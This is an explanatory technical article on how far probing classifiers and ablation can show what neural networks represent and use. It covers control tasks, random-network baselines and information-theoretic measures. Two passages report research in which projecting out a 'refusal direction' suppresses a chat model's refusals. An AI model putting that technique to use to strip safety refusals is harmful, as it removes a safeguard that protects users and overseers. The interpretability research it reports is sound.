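# The limits of probing and ablation as evidence about the inside of neural networks

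## What probes and ablations are, and what they are used to claim

Probing and ablation are methods for studying the inside of an artificial neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers adjusted in training rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. In probing, a researcher trains a small classifier to predict some property of an input from the values the network computes while processing it. In ablation, a researcher removes or overwrites part of the network and records what goes wrong. Researchers use both kinds of result to support claims about where a network holds a piece of information and how that information affects its output. Both methods can mislead, and a growing number of studies, many of them preprints from 2025 and 2026, examine how.

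### Layers, activations and directions

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts a missing or following token. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers, each of which computes new vectors from the old ones. An activation is the vector the network computes at a given layer and position for a given input. Researchers used BERT, a model trained to fill in masked words, in much early probing work. Its standard version has 12 layers, and each activation has 768 numbers.

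BERT and most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running vector that starts as the original token vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Attention layers, which consist of several heads working in parallel, move information from one position in the text to another. They alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which transform the vector at each position separately. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, so different layers can use different parts of the space. What one layer adds stays in the stream until another layer cancels it.

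The individual numbers in the stream have no special significance because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that act on it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore usually look for a property along a direction, a unit vector w in activation space. The dot product h·w gives the position of an activation h along that direction. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a survey by Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), formally defines features as "directions in the network's activation space". Researchers are assuming that a property has such a direction, and experiments have to support that assumption for each property.

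Grammatical number is a convenient example. In "the boys near the car greet the guy", the subject is plural, so the verb must be *greet*, not *greets*, even though the noun just before it is singular. A network that reliably gives *greet* the higher probability must somehow carry the subject's number past the word *car*.

### The probe

The standard linear probe for this property is

p(y=1|h) = sigmoid(w·h + b)

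where h is an activation, y=1 means "plural", w is a vector of weights, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, fit probes of this form to BERT. The researcher runs labelled sentences through the network, saves the activations, and adjusts w and b to minimise cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probe gives the correct label a lower probability. The network itself stays frozen throughout. Scaled to length one, w is the direction that the probe has found.

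The probe is scored on sentences that were not in its training data. Accuracy is the share of correct labels. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen plural example above a randomly chosen singular one. Chance level is 0.5 for AUROC, but for accuracy it depends on the data. If 70 percent of the subjects are singular, a probe that always predicts "singular" is right 70 percent of the time. In the critical review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) gives the hypothetical example of a probe that scores 87.8 and points out that the number means little without a comparison, such as the score from always predicting the majority label, from using simpler word vectors, or from running the same probe on a randomised network.

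The name "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which compared the classifiers to thermometers placed at many points in a network. But Belinkov traces the practice to two 2015 studies of word vectors. Ablation has an older precedent in the lesion studies of neurology, such as Paul Broca's 1861 report linking a patient's loss of speech to damage in the left frontal lobe.

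### Ablation, patching and steering

To ablate a component is to replace its output so that its information no longer reaches later layers. The methods differ in the replacement.

| Intervention | What takes the place of the activation h |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | the average of h over a reference set of inputs |
| Resample ablation | the activation from another input, drawn at random |
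| Optimal ablation | the constant that leaves the model with the lowest loss |
| Projecting out a direction | h' = h - (h·w)w |
| Activation patching | the activation from a chosen contrasting input |
| Steering | h' = h + αw |

Replacing a component's output with zero is the simplest ablation and the hardest to justify. The preprint *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value, since there is no reason it should be neutral for a component that normally outputs something else. Replacing the output with its mean keeps the part that is the same on every input and removes only the part that varies. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) computed the mean over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position, and proposed the optimal constant as an alternative.

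Projection is more selective, because it leaves the rest of the activation alone. The new position along w is h·w - (h·w)(w·w), which is zero because a unit vector has w·w = 1. One projection seldom removes everything a probe can find, so Lasri and colleagues trained a probe, projected out its direction, trained another on what remained, and continued until no linear probe succeeded. (A refit check uses the same step as a test: a new probe on the ablated activations shows whether the information has gone.)

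Activation patching also overwrites activations, but the replacement comes from an input that differs from the original in one chosen respect. For example, one could save an activation from "the boy near the car" and insert it while the network processes "the boys near the car", which changes the subject from plural to singular and little else. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the advantage with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". An activation there carries the language of the sentence, the identity of the landmark and the fact that the sentence concerns a location, so ablating it does damage if the activation matters for any of these. Patching from "The Louvre is in" isolates the landmark's identity. Terminology varies, and Heimersheim and Nanda list "resample ablation" as another name for patching.

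Steering adds a direction instead of removing one. The preprint *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares the two operations on refusal, where a chat model declines a request. Adding a scaled copy of the refusal direction induces refusals, and projecting the direction out suppresses them. Successful steering shows that a direction can push the output one way, but not that the network depends on that direction for its ordinary output.

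### Necessity and sufficiency

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two uses of patching. Copying an activation from a corrupted run into a clean one tests whether the clean activation is necessary for the behaviour. Copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Neither result implies the other. Suppose a component C produces the right output only if A and B are both intact. Corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If C works when either A or B is intact, corrupting A alone has no effect on the output, even though restoring A alone repairs it.

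Real networks contain arrangements of the second sort. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao and Linzen, 2023) compared two kinds of sentence in BERT. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only *author* shows that the main verb should be singular, and reversing the number information at that position, at any layer from 0 to 6, brought BERT's accuracy on the verb close to zero. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb *admires* also shows that the subject is singular, and the same intervention had no effect. Ablating the subject's position in sentences like this would have wrongly suggested that the position plays no part in agreement.

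Zero ablation fits this scheme loosely. *reward-lens* (2026) is a software library for studying reward models, which are networks that score the answers of other models. Its documentation matches the two directions of patching to necessity and sufficiency, but lists zero ablation only as measuring a "component-removal effect".

### Four claims about the same property

Claims about number in a network differ in strength, and published accounts do not always keep them apart:

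- Number is decodable: a stated family of probes can predict it from the activations.
- The network uses it: changing the encoding changes the choice of verb accordingly.
- The network needs it: with the encoding gone, agreement fails.
- The encoding is specific: this component or direction serves number and little else.

A probe alone can show only that information is decodable from a network's representations. Lasri and colleagues found that linear probes removed nearly all uncertainty about the grammatical number of nouns and unmasked verbs at every layer of BERT. They call an encoding functional if the model relies on it and spurious if only the probe does. Probes trained on nouns and verbs together also predicted number almost perfectly, but projecting out the directions they found did little harm at the position of the masked verb. Projecting out directions learned from masked verbs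 alone did affect agreement there. They argue that information must be extractable for the model to use it, but that extractability doesn't prove use. In practice, a linear probe's failure doesn't rule out use either, because the probe can miss an encoding that is nonlinear or at another position.

Hao and Linzen's experiment is unusually strong evidence that a model uses the information a probe finds. They found up to eight directions for grammatical number in BERT by repeated probing, then subtracted α times the activation's component along each. Setting α = 1 removes the component, as in ordinary projection, while α = 2 reverses it, which should turn singular into plural. At layer 8, with eight directions and α = 5, BERT's verbs went from 91.7 percent correct to 84.6 percent incorrect. General damage would push accuracy in choosing between *is* and *are* towards 50 percent, and would not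 obviously make the model reliably wrong. Setting α = 5 multiplies each coordinate by minus four, which ordinary sentences may never produce, but this is less of a concern because smaller values of α had weaker effects of the same kind. Hao and Linzen also obtained similar results on 25 other BERT models trained from different random starts, though this was not an independent replication.

Ablation can show that a network needs a unit for one task but not for another. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a sentence word by word. They set each of its 1,300 hidden units to zero in turn and tested whether it still matched verbs to their subjects. Only two units consistently brought accuracy down to about chance on the hard sentences, where a noun of the opposite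 number comes between the subject and the verb. Without unit 776, accuracy on plural subjects followed by a singular noun fell from 92.0 to 48.0 percent. Without unit 988, accuracy on singular subjects followed by a plural noun fell from 87.2 to 54.2 percent. The network could still handle simple sentences such as "the boy greets the guy" without either unit. A linear classifier could still read the subject's number from the rest of the network for a few words, until the next noun displaced it. The evidence therefore shows that the network needs unit 776 for plural agreement across an intervening noun, but not that it needs the unit for plurals in general.

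To show that an intervention is specific, researchers also have to measure its effect on something other than the target. Hao and Linzen applied their intervention to words that are neither nouns nor verbs and found no change in BERT's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts words. Intervening on eight random directions multiplied perplexity by 52.8 on average. This is good evidence that the number directions carry little that matters for other words, but the two interventions may have differed in size. The size of the change depends on the activation's coordinates along the chosen directions, and a word without grammatical number may have small coordinates along the number directions. There were as many random directions as number directions, but intervening on them did not necessarily change the activations by the same amount. Researchers who use a matched control have to state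 which of these they hold equal.

### How each method can fail

A probe is trained on labelled examples, so it may learn the structure it is meant to detect from whatever the activations happen to contain. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) reports that probes on the decoder of Whisper, a speech recognition model, predicted whether words were singular or plural almost perfectly. Accuracy was also very high when the model's weights were random. A random network has learned no grammar, so the probe probably learned which words are plural, using information about each word's identity that survives in the activations. Alain and Bengio had found a similar effect with images of handwritten digits, where passing the image through untrained layers cut a probe's error from 8 percent to 2 percent. Control tasks measure how much a probe can learn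 in this way by training it on random labels.

Ablating a component can hurt a model's performance even if the component has no role in the task. All later layers take their input from the residual stream, so, as *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains, zeroing an irrelevant component can push relevant ones outside the range of inputs on which they work. In the paper's experiments, zero ablation was too aggressive, and more components had to be left in place to keep performance good. Some of those components may have no role in the task, but a researcher who took every harmful removal as a sign of function would have concluded that they do.

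Projecting out a direction carries the same risk, though it is harder to see. Suppose that singular sentences lie near 4 along the direction for grammatical number and plural ones near 6. Projection moves both to 0, where no ordinary sentence lies, although moving both to 5 would hide the distinction just as well. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) notes that the projected activation is not guaranteed to land at a meaningful location, and reports that projecting out the refusal direction made one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produce nonsense. A model that produces nonsense no longer refuses requests, and it would score about 50 percent on a test of verb agreement, the same as a model that had lost only grammatical number.

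## What a probe's accuracy can show in principle

If a probe predicts grammatical number on sentences it was not trained on, the activations carry information about number. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) argued that this finding reveals very little about the network, because the sentence already carried the same information. Much of the later theory of probing responds to this argument.

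### The data-processing argument

The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about a label y, in bits, before one has seen anything else. H(y|h) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activation h. The difference is the mutual information:

I(y;h) = H(y) - H(y|h)

Pimentel and colleagues treat a probing experiment as an estimate of the mutual information between activations h and labels y. Nobody knows the true distribution of labels given activations, but a probe approximates it, and the probe's expected cross-entropy can't be lower than the conditional entropy H(y|h). Subtracting that cross-entropy from the label entropy H(y) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a probe with lower cross-entropy gives a tighter bound. On this view, a researcher should always use the best probe available, however complex it is.

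Accuracy gives a lower bound too. For a property with two values, Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies

I(y;h) ≥ H(y) - H₂(e)

where e is the probe's error rate (at most one half) and H₂(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. If singular and plural are equally common, a probe that is right 90 percent of the time guarantees at least 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. For a probe that always gives the majority label, the bound is zero.

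The data-processing inequality states that no function of x can carry more information about y than x itself. Activations are a function of the input, so

I(y;h(x)) ≤ I(y;x)

A layer can lose information about a property y of a sentence x, but it can't add any. Pimentel and colleagues assume that BERT never gives two different sentences the same activations h(x). They ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic and argue that an exact collision is extremely unlikely, because there are countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors. If the assumption holds, one could in principle recover the sentence from its activations, so the layer loses no information about y and I(y;h(x)) = I(y;x).

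If a layer gives different sentences different activations, an unrestricted probe with unlimited data could recover the sentence from the activations and predict the property from it. The probe would do equally well on every layer that meets this condition, including the layers of a network with random weights. Its accuracy would depend on how well the property can be predicted from the sentence, which is a fact about the language. The assumption is less safe for a single neuron or attention head, which may discard much of the information about the sentence, so finding that a property survives there is more informative.

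In Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments, real probes fell short of this ideal. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, on predicting parts of speech in eleven languages. In theory, one can recover the word from BERT's activations, so they should carry at least as much information as fastText's vectors. But the estimate for BERT was lower in six of the languages, including Turkish, where the gap was 0.13 bits. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to how difficult it is to train probes on limited data. Even a strong probe therefore partly measures how easy the information is to extract. They recommend that future work define ease of extraction rigorously.

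### An example with two bits

Suppose a network's input is two independent fair bits, x1 and x2, and the property is y = x1 XOR x2, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. One layer copies the input, so h = (x1, x2). The next layer keeps both bits and adds their product.

| Activation | Mutual information with y | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x1, x2) | 1 bit | 50% | 100% |
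| (x1, x2, x1x2) | 1 bit | 100% | 100% |

At the copying layer, H(y) is 1 bit and H(y|h) is zero, because the two bits determine y. A linear probe trained on cross-entropy does best with all its weights at zero, so it gives every input a probability of 0.5 and does no better than guessing. (A straight line can separate three of the four inputs correctly, but never all four.) A two-layer probe can compute

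y = ReLU(x1 + x2) - 2 ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1)

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. This is right for every input.

The copying layer represents y in the sense that it contains everything needed to work y out. But the network has not yet compared the two bits, so the probe has to. Once the next layer has computed the product x1x2, a linear probe can read y directly, because y = x1 + x2 - 2x1x2. The mutual information between the layer and y is 1 bit in both cases, so it can't distinguish a layer that has done most of the computation of y from one that has only copied the inputs.

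### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that does distinguish them. They start from a predictive family V, the set of predictors that an observer may use, and define

H_V(y|h) = the lowest expected cross-entropy that any predictor in V achieves given h

I_V(h→y) = H_V(y) - H_V(y|h)

where H_V(y) is the same quantity for predictors that see no input. If V contains every function, I_V is the ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, the copying layer has 0 bits of usable information about y and the next layer has 1 bit.

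Xu and colleagues illustrate the idea with encryption. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with the sender's plans, but only someone with enormous computing power could use the encrypted version. Decryption creates usable information, which Xu and colleagues describe as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says there is no violation, because processing only makes existing information more usable. The two papers agree on the mathematics and differ only in how they describe it.

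Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, applied the measure to probes and replied to Pimentel and colleagues that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing". They point out that if each sentence were given its own integer, the integer would have the same mutual information with any property as BERT's activations, but would be far less useful. They treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property, so a probing result is a claim about a particular family of probes, such as "a linear probe can extract 0.8 bits".

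A property may also be easy to extract from the input itself, so a probe can find it even if the network did nothing to make it easier to extract. Hewitt and colleagues therefore train one probe on a baseline B together with h, train another on B with zeros in place of h, and subtract the second score from the first. They tested this on ELMo, an older language model with two layers above its word vectors. When they probed the layers and the word vectors separately and subtracted the word vectors' score from each layer's, part-of-speech information fell from 0.20 bits in the first layer to 0.16 in the second. When they gave the word vectors to both probes, it fell only from 0.22 to 0.20. About half of the apparent loss was therefore information that the word vectors already supplied.

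### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction by the effort it takes to learn the property. In their setup, Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe lets her compress the labels, but Bob doesn't have the probe, so the bits needed to convey it count too.

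In their online code, Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a probe architecture and a training procedure, including the random seed. Alice sends the first t₁ labels uncompressed, at log₂K bits each for K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until all n labels have been sent. The total length is

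L = t₁ log₂K - Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations)

where the sum runs over the blocks after the first and θᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels. Voita and Titov put the block boundaries at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 percent of the data and so on, roughly doubling up to 100 percent. If a probe learns the property from few examples, its later predictions are good early on and the code is short.

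A probe predicting part-of-speech tags from ELMo had an accuracy of 97.48 percent on the first layer and 97.31 percent on the second with one random seed, but 97.38 and 97.48 percent with another, so the ranking of the layers reversed. Description length differed clearly between the layers, at 96 and 115 kilobits, and was stable across seeds. It was also much greater for control tasks, even where accuracy was similar or higher.

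Description length still depends on the probe family, as Hewitt and colleagues note. A short description also doesn't show that the network computed anything. The two-bit example has only four distinct inputs, so a two-layer probe could learn XOR from a few examples at the copying layer. A researcher would also have to measure the description length from the raw input and credit the network only with the reduction.

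### Linear and non-linear probes

The usual argument for linear probes is that they can compute little on their own. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), a preprint on spatial reasoning from text, uses them for this reason, since a non-linear probe might solve the task independently. In its preliminary experiments, non-linear probes had higher accuracy but led to the same conclusions. Another argument is that attention heads and MLP layers in transformers begin by multiplying their (normalised) input by a matrix, so whatever a linear probe can read from the residual stream is also easy for the next layer to read.

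For some properties, a linear probe seems to miss little. The preprint *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) compared linear and MLP probes on words' dictionary forms and grammatical endings. In English, Chinese, German, French and Russian, the MLP's selectivity was mostly similar to or lower than the linear probe's, but in Turkish it was higher for several families of models.

A failed linear probe does not show that the information is absent. One example is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026, preprint) reports that linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. When Nanda and colleagues relabelled the stones in 2023 as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, linear probes reached 99 percent. The two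 labellings are related by XOR, because a stone's colour depends on both whether it belongs to the player about to move and which player that is. The model encoded the board linearly, but the earlier probes had been trained on a different labelling.

Relabelling may not always help. Lee and colleagues list a recurrent network that encodes a token's position in concentric shells, and no flat boundary can separate an inner shell from an outer one. They also list language models that place the days of the week around a circle. A linear probe with one weight vector per day could tell seven points on a circle apart, so its success would not show that each day has its own direction.

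A researcher whose linear probe fails can try a non-linear one, but that probe may again be computing y itself. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), another preprint, defines a "probe gap" as the accuracy of an MLP-based readout minus that of a linear one, and interprets a large gap as non-linear encoding. At the copying layer the gap would be 50 percentage points, even though that layer encodes nothing beyond its input. The gap alone therefore doesn't show whether a layer encodes y non-linearly or only contains ingredients that the probe combines into y.

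A linear probe's success can also be misleading. If a network passed the two bits through a large enough layer of random non-linear units, a linear probe could read their XOR from the layer's output. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) explains that with enough random features, practically any sufficiently smooth property becomes linearly decodable. In the paper's simulation, linear probes recovered two hidden coordinates almost perfectly from an untrained network once it had about 100 units.

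A preprint from October 2026, which has no known replication, suggests also running the regression backwards, from the property to the activations, to measure how much of the variation in the activations the property explains. With 1,024 units, the coordinates explained 99 percent of the variation in a network trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), 78 percent in one trained without it, and about 20 percent in an untrained network. Decoding the coordinates from the activations was close to perfect in all three. A low score on the backward regression rules out the claim that the property dominates the activations, but the network could still use a property that explains little of the variation.

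### Harding's criteria for representation

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) draws on the philosophy of cognitive science to propose three conditions for saying that activations represent a property. Harding presents them as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a complete definition.

| Criterion | Condition | Proposed test |
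|---|---|---|
| Information | The activations bear information about the property | A probe predicts the property with low enough cross-entropy |
| Use | The system uses that information to perform its task | Reducing the information, and leaving other properties alone, makes the output worse |
| Misrepresentation | The activations can be wrong about the property | Moving an activation towards the true label, and leaving other properties alone, improves the output |

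Probe accuracy can show that a layer meets the Information criterion, if the accuracy is far enough above the majority baseline. But the copying layer also meets this criterion and, if Pimentel and colleagues are right, so does almost any full layer, for any property one can predict from the sentence.

A probe's accuracy can't establish Use because, as Belinkov points out, a probing experiment leaves out the network's original task. The probe would score the same whether the layers after the copying layer computed XOR or ignored both bits. Harding's test requires an intervention that reduces the information available to every probe that plausibly reads the activations as the later layers do. This gives a principled way to choose between linear and non-linear probes, since the probe should resemble the later layers, but Harding leaves open how to decide which probes qualify. Interventions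 have a similar problem when researchers allow very expressive maps between activations and the variables in their hypothesis.

The test must also leave other properties intact. In Harding's example, BERT has to choose between "waves" and "wave" in "The man with the children [MASK] at us". If an intervention on grammatical number also damaged BERT's encoding of the sentence's structure, a wrong verb would not show that BERT had been using number.

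Accuracy also cannot establish Misrepresentation. Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a probe labels "waltzes" a verb. BERT may have represented the noun as a verb, or the probe's label may be wrong. Training the probe on correct labels makes this harder to settle, because a probe that corrects BERT's errors will score higher than one that reproduces them. Harding would instead shift the activation towards "noun", leave the other properties unchanged, and see whether BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

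## Probing experiments with random labels, random networks and confounded data

A probe's accuracy can come from the network, from what the probe learned in its own training, or from something in the data that correlates with the labels. Researchers try to separate these explanations by changing the labels, the network or the data and running the same probe again. Each comparison rules out only some of the explanations for a high score.

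### Random labels

A probe can predict a word's part of speech by recognising the word and remembering its usual tag. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can memorise in this way. Their control task keeps the 45 tags of the real task but gives each distinct word a tag drawn at random, with roughly the same frequencies as the real tags. Every occurrence of the word has that tag, whatever its role in the sentence. If "run" is given the adjective tag, it counts as an adjective in both "they run" and "a long run". To predict these tags, a probe has to identify each word from its activation and remember the word's tag. It can also do this on new sentences if the words appeared in its training data.

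They built a similar control for dependency edges, where the probe has to find each word's parent in the sentence's grammatical tree. In the control version, each distinct word is randomly assigned one of three rules: its parent is always itself, always the first word of the sentence, or always the last word.

Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on the first layer of ELMo, using about 40,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated English text. For pairs of words, the bilinear probe in the table is the counterpart of a linear probe. The MLPs have 1,000 units in each hidden layer.

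| Task | Probe | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | -0.7 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

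The MLP with one hidden layer beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on real part-of-speech tags and by 21.6 points on random ones. On dependency edges, it learned the random rules slightly better than the real grammar. Its high accuracy on the real tasks is therefore weak evidence that ELMo's activations are organised by grammar, because the probe could reach similar accuracy on labels unrelated to grammar.

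Most of this capacity was unnecessary. Cutting the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its accuracy on the part-of-speech control task from 92.8 to 80.6 percent, but its accuracy on the real task only from 97.3 to 97.2. Weight decay also made probes more selective, and so did training part-of-speech probes on fewer sentences. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, but it mostly didn't make the MLPs more selective. After this tuning, the most accurate probe for dependency edges was still an MLP (92.8 percent, against 91.0 for the bilinear probe), so a researcher who uses only the most selective probe may miss some information that a non-linear probe can find.

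Hewitt and Liang also compared the errors of ten linear probes and ten MLPs. The MLPs often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, whereas the treebank labels it as singular. They hypothesise that the MLPs separately detected the plural ending and that the word was part of a name, then combined the two, which a linear probe is less able to do. If so, the MLPs were building a distinction that the network hadn't made. High selectivity makes simple memorisation of words a less likely explanation for a probe's accuracy, but it doesn't rule out that the probe combines features in this way.

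### Selectivity and the choice of layer

Earlier studies had found that probes predict parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang ran the linear probe on both layers and on an untrained network, which passed ELMo's trained word vectors through a recurrent layer with random weights. The control accuracies of the untrained network and the second layer can be calculated by subtraction.

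| Activations | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The first layer had higher accuracy, but the second had higher selectivity. The same was true with an MLP probe for parts of speech, where the first layer had an accuracy of 97.3 percent and a selectivity of 4.5, and the second had 97.0 percent and 8.8. For dependency edges, the layers' ranking also depended on the measure with the MLP, but not with the bilinear probe, where the first layer had both higher accuracy and higher selectivity (6.7 against 6.2).

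The second layer's higher selectivity comes entirely from its lower control accuracy. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes use the word's identity to help predict its tag, and that this identity is harder to read in the second layer. The first layer's small lead in accuracy may therefore have little to do with grammar. But the comparison does not show that the second layer represents parts of speech better, because a layer could become more selective just by losing information about which word it is processing. The first layer does better on Voita and Titov's description length measure.

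### Random labels on a random network

Hewitt and Liang say that only the probe itself can learn a control task, because no network was trained on the random labels. If control accuracy measured only the probe, it should not depend on which network the activations come from. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting* with GPT-2, a language model with 12 layers and 117 million parameters, and a copy of GPT-2 with all its parameters reset to random values.

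The experiment used a logistic regression probe, an MLP and a new method based on prompting. The prompting method trains a set of vectors placed before the input. GPT-2 stays frozen and outputs the label itself. The table gives accuracy on parts of speech and on the control task.

| Method | GPT-2, real (%) | GPT-2, control (%) | Random copy, real (%) | Random copy, control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
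| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Logistic regression probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| Always the commonest label | 12.58 | 6.58 | 12.58 | 6.58 |

Control accuracy fell with every method when the network was random, by 24 points for the MLP and 67 for prompting. Control accuracy therefore also measures how easily a probe can read a word's identity from the activations, as the comparison of ELMo's layers had suggested. On a single layer, it still shows how well each probe can memorise words. But a difference in selectivity between two layers or two networks could come from a difference in part-of-speech information or in how easily a probe can read word identities.

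The two controls also rank the methods differently. Prompting is the least selective of the three on GPT-2, with a gap of 19.80 points against 40.81 for logistic regression. But it learns almost nothing from the random copy, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that it relies on what GPT-2 learned in training. They acknowledge that the noise in a random network may instead stop the trained vectors from learning the task at all. A method can therefore have low accuracy on a random network because it is hard to train there, which is little evidence of what it could learn from a trained one. Prompting also isn't a probe in the usual sense, because the added vectors affect every later layer and so change the activations it depends on.

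### Untrained networks

"Random network" can refer to several baselines. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers after them, and a linear probe still reached 96.3 percent on parts of speech. Li and colleagues reset everything, including the word vectors, and their MLP probe reached 47.89 percent. The two experiments used different data and architectures, but trained word vectors probably explain much of the gap, since they contain a lot of information about parts of speech. Randomising only the later layers tests what those layers add to the word vectors, while a full reset tests what training added as a whole.

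*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (preprint, December 2025, since revised) proposes using random networks as a routine statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because the researchers deliberately tested many locations in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, standard analysis found regions that predicted the emotions in the photographs. The preprint reproduces the effect in a BERT model with random weights. Across 300 film reviews, some principal components of the model's activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

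A standard correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations. The probe is harder to deal with, because its accuracy may be well above chance on a random network for good reasons, such as the words of the review surviving in the activations. The preprint therefore compares the trained network with B random ones instead of with chance:

p = (1 + number of random networks whose score is at least as high) / (B + 1)

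With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. With 20, it is about 0.048, so 20 are just enough for a test at the 5 percent level.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained linear probes for sentiment on every layer of BERT, using 1,000 reviews. The probes all beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer of 100 randomly reset copies. The gap grew in later layers, so the result is better read as inconclusive than as proof that training added nothing. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. According to the preprint, the other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it was already in the token vectors and survived passing through the random layers.

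The third experiment repeated an earlier study of whether language models contain a map of the world. The researchers gave place names to Pythia-160m, a small open language model, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. Here the random networks kept the trained token vectors, and only the layers above them had random weights. Probes on the token vectors alone had an R² (the share of the variation they explain) of about 0.45, compared with about 0.38 after the random layers. Probes on the trained layers did slightly better than those on the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the last layers. Much of the apparent map was therefore already in the token vectors, though the trained layers added to it.

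When a trained network passes this test, its architecture and inputs alone probably don't explain the probe's accuracy. But training might instead have made it easier to read a different feature that only correlates with the property. The test also doesn't show that the network uses the property. These experiments have no known independent replication.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* draws a broader conclusion from these results: researchers should treat an explanation of a network as an estimate, inferred from limited data, that could turn out to be wrong. The preprint separates four ways for such an estimate to fail:

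- Estimation error: the result depends on the random seed, the sample of inputs, or how many things the researcher tested.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the kind considered fits the network badly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Mismatch between measurement and claim: for example, a researcher shows that a linear probe can read a property and reports that the network computes it.

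Larger samples and corrections for multiple tests help with estimation error, and random networks help with some mismatches. The preprint considers non-identifiability the deepest problem. To state it precisely, the preprint defines an explanation as a simpler model e that answers questions about the network C. The researcher chooses a distribution μ of questions q, a class E of permitted explanations and a measure D of how far apart two answers are. The risk of an explanation is its average error:

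L(e) = E_{q~μ}[D(q(C), S_e(q))]

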